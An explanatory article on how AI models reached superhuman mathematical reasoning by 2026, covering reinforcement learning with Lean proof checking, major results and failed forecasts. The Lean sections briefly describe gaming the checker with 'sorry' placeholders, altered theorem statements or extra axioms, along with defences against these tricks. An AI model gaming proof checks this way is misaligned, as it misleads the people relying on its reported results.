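# Whether superhuman mathematical reasoning in AI is desirable, and what it means for mathematicians and AI scientists

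## What is superhuman mathematical reasoning, and how do AI models acquire it?

Superhuman mathematical reasoning is the ability to solve problems that the best human mathematicians, given years, have not solved. AI systems reached it in 2026. The best-known example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof in November with the company's model, Claude.

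Some people have worked towards this ability for years, and others have dreaded it. Thang Luong, who heads Google DeepMind's Superhuman Reasoning team, told Nature he hoped that AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, perhaps by 2030. Alpöge described his own proof as the dawn of something far greater across science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, compared the same proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reprints both statements. Yudkowsky is worried because he expects the methods to work for anything a computer can test, including improvements to AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility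 that the skill may not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that could settle the hardest conjectures might still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

### What "superhuman" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word, which covers several abilities that need not arrive together.

Speed is the most familiar kind of superhuman ability. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, used GPT-5.5 Pro to finish routine work in one day that would earlier have taken him weeks. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, twice watched a later model solve on its first attempt a problem he had already spent considerable time on. Neither case requires an ability that people lack. Breadth of knowledge is another kind of superhuman ability, since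 a model has read far more of the literature than anyone could in a lifetime. In a March 2026 interview summarised by Hvylya, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that AI's strength was breadth and humans' was depth. He expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics for a long time, but he was speaking before the results of that autumn.

Another kind of mathematical reasoning is solving posed problems, which means proving or refuting a precise statement when nobody knows whether it is true. Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds of such problems, posed one in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. According to Nature, people who tried it usually began by translating it into probability theory. An OpenAI model solved it in Erdős's original terms. Speed alone does not explain this, since the human attempts had all started the same way.

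Explaining a proof is a separate skill from finding one, and AI models have so far been weak at it. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, a question many had tried and failed to settle. Claude wrote the accompanying paper of nearly 100 pages, which Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, described to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Some of this weakness may come from a lack of effort. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI, whose team's model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, called the style of its proofs "a little atrocious". He added that the team knew how to make them more readable but had not tried hard to do so.

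Theory-building means inventing definitions, concepts and questions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) says his second-best result is a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Nearly all the work lay in finding those preliminaries. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* concluded in August 2026 that AI was very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building deep new theory. The Riemann proof came three months later, and it is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet how much new theory it contains.

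People who debate whether superhuman mathematics is desirable usually mean solving posed problems. The evidence is strongest for this ability, and the models' training rewards it most directly.

### From text to proofs

A large language model begins as a program that predicts text. During pre-training, developers show it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at guessing the next word or fragment of a word. Ju and Dong (2026) point out in their survey *AI for Mathematics* that mathematics suits this training well, because a derivation is a series of steps, each of which can be treated like a next word. Developers who want a model to be good at mathematics also add filtered text from textbooks, research papers and the better parts of the web. The resulting model can continue a proof plausibly, but it has learned mainly what proofs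 look like, and a wrong step often looks much like a right one.

In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a problem, let it make many attempts, and strengthen whatever led to a good result. In the simplest case, the problem has a numerical answer and a short program compares the model's number with the correct one, so nobody has to write out the right steps. If splitting a problem into cases or going back to look for a mistake tends to come before correct answers, the training makes those habits more common. A model trained in this way to write out many steps before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first to become widely known.

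Ju and Dong tested several models on 100 questions from undergraduate final examinations at Peking University, and human experts marked the answers. GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model, averaged 59.6 out of 100. The reasoning models scored between 85.0 (DeepSeek-R1) and 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), with o1 at 89.7. The newer models had other advantages over GPT-4 besides reinforcement learning, so the gap does not measure its effect alone. The scores are also out of date, because undergraduate examinations no longer separate the best models.

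A reasoning model also improves if its users let it work for longer. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the host said that models had gone from roughly a tenth of a minute of reasoning per problem in 2024 to a hundred minutes in 2025. Wei estimated that a good student needs a few seconds for a grade-school problem and about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem, while a research problem might take 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award and had taken up whole careers, were "still very far away". A little over a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the first of the seven to be solved by AI. Wei's colleague Noam Brown pointed out that longer reasoning slows down testing, because if a model thinks for a month, each test of it takes a month too.

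One way to get around a time limit is to run many copies of a model at once. Tao thought this made it unfair to compare AI with a schoolchild at a desk, telling IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason* that a human solves alone but an AI "can think as a crowd." Brown confirmed that OpenAI's Olympiad entry ran many copies but would not describe the technique in detail, and labs generally publish little about how they build their strongest systems.

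A much larger group worked together in August 2026, when Claude wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents (copies of the model that act on their own over many steps) define concepts, prove intermediate results and build on one another's work. In eleven days they wrote 13 million lines, using about 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped to build the platform, describes its core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can work on one branch while others work on the rest. This works only if agents can rely on results from elsewhere in the tree without re-reading the proofs, which a proof checker allows them to do.

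### A small proof in Lean

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert strictly defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies this statement" (as restated in Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Anyone can check such a list line by line, without insight or knowledge of where it leads. Human mathematicians almost never write this way, because they skip whatever a trained reader can fill in.

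Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write proofs in full. It treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In many programming languages, a function declared to return a number will not compile if it returns a word. Similarly, Lean rejects a proof if its type does not match the theorem. A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The version here is adapted from Lean's own tutorial:

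```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even if there exists (∃) some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. The next line states the theorem, which turns a proof `hm` that *m* is even and a proof `hn` that *n* is even into a proof that *m* + *n* is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

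Since *m* is even, there is a number *j* with *m* = 2*j*, and `hj` is the name of that fact. Likewise, there is a *k* with *n* = 2*k*. To show that *m* + *n* is even, we need a number whose double is *m* + *n*, and the proof uses *j* + *k*. It remains to show that *m* + *n* = 2(*j* + *k*). The instruction `rw` replaces *m* with 2*j* and *n* with 2*k*, then multiplies out the bracket on the right using a library fact called `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are now 2*j* + 2*k*, so Lean accepts the theorem.

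If a model had offered *j* × *k* instead, the right-hand side after the first two rewrites would be 2(*j* × *k*). Lean would stop with an error because there is no sum inside the bracket to multiply out. A model could also cheat by using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which lets people work on a long argument piece by piece. A file that contains `sorry` still compiles, with a warning, so any training scheme has to count it as a failure.

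A proof attempt that Lean accepts without placeholders earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. One common method compares attempts at the same theorem. If a model writes eight proofs and two pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Training then makes each proof more or less likely in proportion to that difference. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) traces the approach through the DeepSeek-Prover models. The first learned from machine-made Lean proofs, and the second added rewards from the Lean checker and a search through possible proof steps.

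If all eight attempts fail, as they usually do with a really hard theorem, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, dealt with this by having one part of the system write problems for another part to solve. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, explains in the magazine Asterisk that when AlphaProof couldn't prove a theorem, it generated similar but easier ones, learned from those, and worked up towards the original.

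### Why mathematics suits this training

Marblestone compares mathematics with Go, which DeepMind's programs mastered by playing against themselves. Go has a rule that determines who won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result without human judges. Most of what people want from a language model has no such rule. Human judges have to decide whether a condolence letter is good, for example, and they are slow and expensive and can be swayed by charm. Mathematics is nearly as open-ended as language, since there is no limit to the statements one can write down, but a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Feedback also comes faster than in chemistry, where researchers have to wait for reactions.

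Human referees are less reliable than their reputation suggests. Ju and Dong recall that in 1994 the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected mathematics journals, published a paper with a negative answer to the Busemann–Petty problem, a question in geometry, for every dimension from four upwards. A 1999 paper proved that the answer in dimension four is positive. A model rewarded by human graders would sometimes be rewarded for mistakes like that one.

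Formal checkers do not fully explain how AI models acquire this ability. OpenAI's Olympiad team deliberately avoided Lean in 2025. Its model wrote ordinary mathematical prose, and three former medallists graded each final proof. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the team was excited by progress on tasks where correctness is hard to verify, because informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than anyone can formalise. He did not explain how the team produced a training signal for such tasks, and how far the gains carry over to other fields depends a good deal on that method.

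### What a checker cannot tell

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives. Change the definition in the example by a few characters:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = k
```

Now every number counts as even, because *k* can be *n* itself. Lean will accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it will also accept a proof that 7 is even. The logic is valid, but the word "even" no longer means what a reader takes it to mean. Mistakes like this are harder to spot when a definition rests on fifty others than when it fits on one line.

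For that reason, *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, uses Lean to certify that the code is well formed and has no gaps, and a separate judge to decide whether it is faithful to the original. Sometimes the original is itself unclear, and a proof checker cannot help with that. In January 2026, Erdős problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that an AI was recognised as having solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording on the website was vague at the time and that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended.

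People can also cheat by altering the theorem or adding an extra axiom to get a proof that compiles, and users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* discuss what to do about them. The remedy is to settle the statement before work on the proof starts. *h1* (2026), the paper on a rival prover, describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor to AlphaProof, may edit only marked regions of the files it works on. Comparator, which Lean lists among the launches of June 2026, exports a finished proof and checks it again independently. For the Riemann proof, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several separate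 checkers then went through an exported copy, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files. A mismatch is very unlikely for a theorem this famous, because many people had already examined its statement, but an obscure result with newly written definitions deserves more suspicion.

The same flaw does little harm during training. Marblestone notes that AlphaProof's automatic translations often produced statements nobody had meant. The model can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem, because the reasoning is valid.

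Checking a proof doesn't show whether the result matters. Lean would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way it accepts a proof of `even_plus_even`. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, has suggested that an interesting conjecture might be one that packs a lot of mathematical knowledge into a short statement. A computer could in principle measure this, but the proposal is still only an idea. This kind of training also doesn't directly reward good definitions, which is a plausible reason why models have advanced so far in proving theorems while there is little evidence that they can build theories.

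### General models and narrow provers

These methods have produced both narrow provers, which do little besides mathematics, and general models, which use the same weights for mathematics as for writing letters and computer programs. The earliest successes were narrow. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, combined a program that mechanically works out every consequence of a geometrical diagram with a language model that suggested useful extra points when the program had no more deductions to make. Ju and Dong say that such systems need far less data and computing power than general models, but rarely transfer to another part of mathematics without heavy rebuilding.

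General models have overtaken specialised ones at the Olympiad. In 2024 the specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal. In 2025 general models from Google and OpenAI, working in ordinary language, each scored 35, a gold medal. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved all six problems in a single attempt, according to *When machines do math* in The Indian Express. Brown, who had spent years on programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, explained the change in 2025 by saying that AI was moving so quickly that building something that could do only one task no longer seemed a good use of time.

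Developers still build AI systems specifically to prove theorems. On the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Math, Inc.'s Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. It started from a plan prepared by humans for the 8-dimensional case and from the published paper for the 24-dimensional case. In May 2026, DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine Erdős problems by itself.

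The two kinds of model often work together. To solve Erdős problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a specialised Lean prover, turned it into a checked proof. By August, Claude, also a general model, could do both jobs. Its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

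## How far has AI gone beyond human mathematicians?

AI models went from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are hard but their setters already know the answers. Unsolved problems still looked out of reach. That October an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A year later OpenAI published hundreds of AI solutions to open problems on a single day.

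### The first well-known problems

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. Erdős knew an arrangement that gives slightly more than *n* such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum number of pairs grows like *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* gets larger. The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The combinatorialist Noga Alon, in a comment published by OpenAI, called this an outstanding achievement and said he had heard Erdős raise the problem in several lectures.

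Most mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right, so they looked for a proof. The counterexample also uses algebraic number theory, which specialists in this kind of geometry rarely need. Schneier on Security suggests that an expert in that subject who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to try. Within a week, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

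In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture is about maps that move every point according to polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Claude found a map that meets the condition but has no such inverse. Anyone can quickly check an example like this with algebra, so the difficulty lay in finding it among a vast number of candidates.

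On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. One was a "non-sofic" group, meaning a group (an algebraic object that describes symmetries) that finite groups cannot approximate in a particular sense. Group theorists had long wondered whether any such group existed. Another result showed that it is hard to compute even roughly the nearest point in a high-dimensional grid, a problem that matters to newer forms of encryption. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

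OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, took this to mean $2,000 per problem, though OpenAI's wording suggests a total for all ten. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution. The cost per solution could therefore be much higher than either figure.

### Navier–Stokes

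On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had previously settled only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and people use them to forecast weather and design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to even out irregularities, but nobody had shown whether it always does so fast enough to keep the flow smooth.

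OpenAI's model described a fluid flow that breaks down, in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The Navier-Stokes equations balance a fluid's acceleration, momentum transfer, pressure and viscosity against any outside force. In this flow, those four terms become enormous but cancel so exactly that the outside force stays smooth. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem* explains that this settles statements C and D in the official version of the problem by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Those statements allow an outside force, so OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can break down without one.

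The effort was far larger than earlier ones. About 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

OpenAI had launched the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had in fact spent almost a year on a related problem about fluids without viscosity, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer, according to Willison's post on the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI later denied seeing their work or using any specific user's data to solve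 the problem. But it acknowledged that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, but their news got little attention because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day.

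### October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, a collection that some mathematicians call "The Drop". The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families, each made up of a main result and related arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Other totals differ because people have counted different things at different times. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* reported 377 new results, Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reported more than 350, and Understanding AI gave a total of 706 in late November. OpenAI's own announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total.

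The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. The rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but nobody outside the company could test this at the time because it had not released the model. One exception was the result on the Riemann zeta function, and people also edited its write-up, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

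The collection contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. It also settles the free group factor problem, a question about infinite algebraic systems that had been open since the 1940s. A widely shared tally by a group called Proof of Atlas credited the release with solving 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) cautions that OpenAI had not said which of these were complete solutions and which were smaller technical advances. The release solved none of the five remaining Millennium problems, although several papers are relevant to them.

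Another result is a new method for multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, which is one of the most common operations in computing. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Since 1969, mathematicians have found methods that need fewer steps for very large matrices, lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The new method has an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25, The News International reports, so doubling *n* means only about 4.8 times the work. It has no practical use yet because nobody has found a case where it is faster on real matrices, according to a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

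Critics objected to how OpenAI published the papers. At release, Lean proofs covered the main results of only 162 of the 722, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain mistakes. Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, asked why the company wanted to publish hundreds of unchecked solutions at once. Peter Woit, a physicist in Columbia University's mathematics department, called the release a "slopocalypse". On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated its argument and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mowshowitz notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low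 rate, but mathematicians had had only a day to check the papers.

OpenAI released three more results on 26 October. One concerned the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for years to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would have to turn into understanding.

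The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically sound without approximations. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI's model produced a 1,147-page proof and about a million lines of Lean. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, although they wrote that they did not claim to understand the proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

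As with the altered definition of "even", the hard part was checking that the theorem meant what it was supposed to mean. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit still denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. This disagreement is about what the theorem means for physics, which Lean cannot settle.

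### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer at a predictable rate, though they seem to appear at random. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below a given number. It gives about 78,627 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If true, the Riemann hypothesis limits how far off such an estimate can be.

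Bernhard Riemann approached the question through the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

This sum also equals a product that involves only the primes, so the function carries information about them. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. It has infinitely many other zeros, all in a vertical strip where the real part lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all of these have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one line.

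Each zero adds a correction to the estimated number of primes below *x*, and the size of the correction is roughly *x* raised to the power of the zero's real part. If all the zeros lie on the line, the error stays close to the square root of *x*. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. With the hypothesis proved, mathematicians know the estimate is off by no more than a few times 10^12, so about the first ten digits are right.

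AI models approached the proof in stages. In August an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, Jarred Sumner, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic wrote then that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

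The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, showing that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who had proved this would have received an instant Fields Medal. The result was still much weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. When used to estimate the number of primes below 10^24, it allows an error of around 10^21, which leaves little more than the first digit certain.

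Alpöge finished his proof late on 15 November, about six weeks after the October release. He waited until Anthropic had gone public, and on 20 November he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean on his website. He had set the direction of the work, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude had also written an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, which ran to more than a quarter of a million pages. Alpöge decided not to publish it, calling it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to Hindustan Times. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, considers this version "vastly more important".

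Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors, and its five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a checker written in a different programming language from Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof.

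Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that one program can usefully check another's work because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in versions written in other languages. Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. On 22 November a few of the slowest checks were still running, but none of the finished ones had found an error, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). A later version of about 76,000 lines also passed.

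The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the million-dollar prize, so the listing is not evidence against the proof.

A second attempt, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, appeared hours after Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had worked on the generalised hypothesis without AI for nearly 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been commenting on the manuscript for months, and they expected to need another year. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Conrad felt they had to speak up, because people would otherwise conclude that human creativity now requires AI. Ravi Vakil, another Stanford mathematician,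 posted the 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*, on his blog and asked others to check it.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the argument with the help of AI models. He did not take a position on whether the strategy was sound. The draft was unfinished, and on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. His goal was broader than Alpöge's because he was working on a larger family of functions. If his strategy works, one person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis given enough years, and Claude's advantage on this problem would look more like speed. If it fails, there is no sign that anyone was close to a proof without AI.

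### How badly forecasts missed

Almost nobody expected these results so soon. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, their estimate was 2035. Terence Tao guessed "maybe 2050" 35 days before Alpöge published. Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz, who collected these forecasts, adds that many Metaculus users do not keep their predictions up to date, so the site's estimates were probably later than what people actually expected.

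The superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did little better. Those interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In August The Decoder wrote that AI was no closer than humans to solving the remaining Millennium problems. It also noted that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of the research group Epoch AI's list of open problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a month later.

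A few people made better predictions. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won. In July 2026, a writer who posts under the name Myk published a story in which the proof arrives on 21 November 2026, which turned out to be the day the Lean community certified it. With so many people making predictions, somebody was likely to come close, so these successes do not show that the date was foreseeable.

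Forecasters may now be making the opposite mistake. After the Riemann proof, one prediction market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction.

### The question of theory-building

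Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal and joined OpenAI's safety team in July 2026, predicted that summer in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". That looks right for solving posed problems, but nobody has yet shown that AI can be superhuman at building theories.

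In the essay he co-wrote in August, Bruce Schneier based his doubts about AI's ability to build theories on the kinds of result it had produced. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques where experts had not thought to use them. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress as Tsimerman, expected mathematicians to supply new theories and frameworks while AI handled the technical details. "The AI will get stronger, but then we'll redefine what are technical details," he said.

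Tsimerman objects that people keep moving the line, saying first that a model that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that a model that could win competitions would never do research. Greg Burnham, who designs tests of AI at Epoch AI, thinks that mathematicians tend to judge what models can do now without asking where the trend leads. He grants that AI might stop improving before it can invent theories, and thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome. Schneier's essay is closer to this view than its title suggests, since he and his co-authors expected AI to acquire the missing kind of creativity, probably "sooner rather than later".

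Much of what has happened since then fits the sceptics' description. Keating said the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had already explored but had not put together. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of that problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

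The Riemann proof is a harder test, because many mathematicians had assumed that it would require new theory. Tao said in March that it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann result, while James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it too early to tell how much of it is new. The sceptics' main claim is out of date if the proof contains a new theory. Even if the proof only combines existing ideas and their claim could still be right, combining existing ideas can take AI much further than they assumed.

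AI has also hardly begun to choose which questions to work on. Nearly all of these results answer questions that people had already posed, and OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems for the October release. The August result on the zeros is a partial exception, because Sumner had asked for a proof of the whole hypothesis and Claude turned to a related problem where it could make progress. However, mathematicians had also been working on that problem for decades.

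## Why do people want AI with superhuman mathematical ability?

Some people want AI with superhuman mathematical ability to get answers to old questions, and others expect practical benefits. AI companies hope that a model that can complete a long proof without a mistake will also reason better about everything else. Many mathematicians, however, suspect that the companies mostly want publicity.

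### Answers for their own sake

Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, has promoted machine learning to his colleagues since 2017. At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, he was uneasy that AI did mathematics so well without understanding it. But he badly wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and if human mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one, he would accept that, according to Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*

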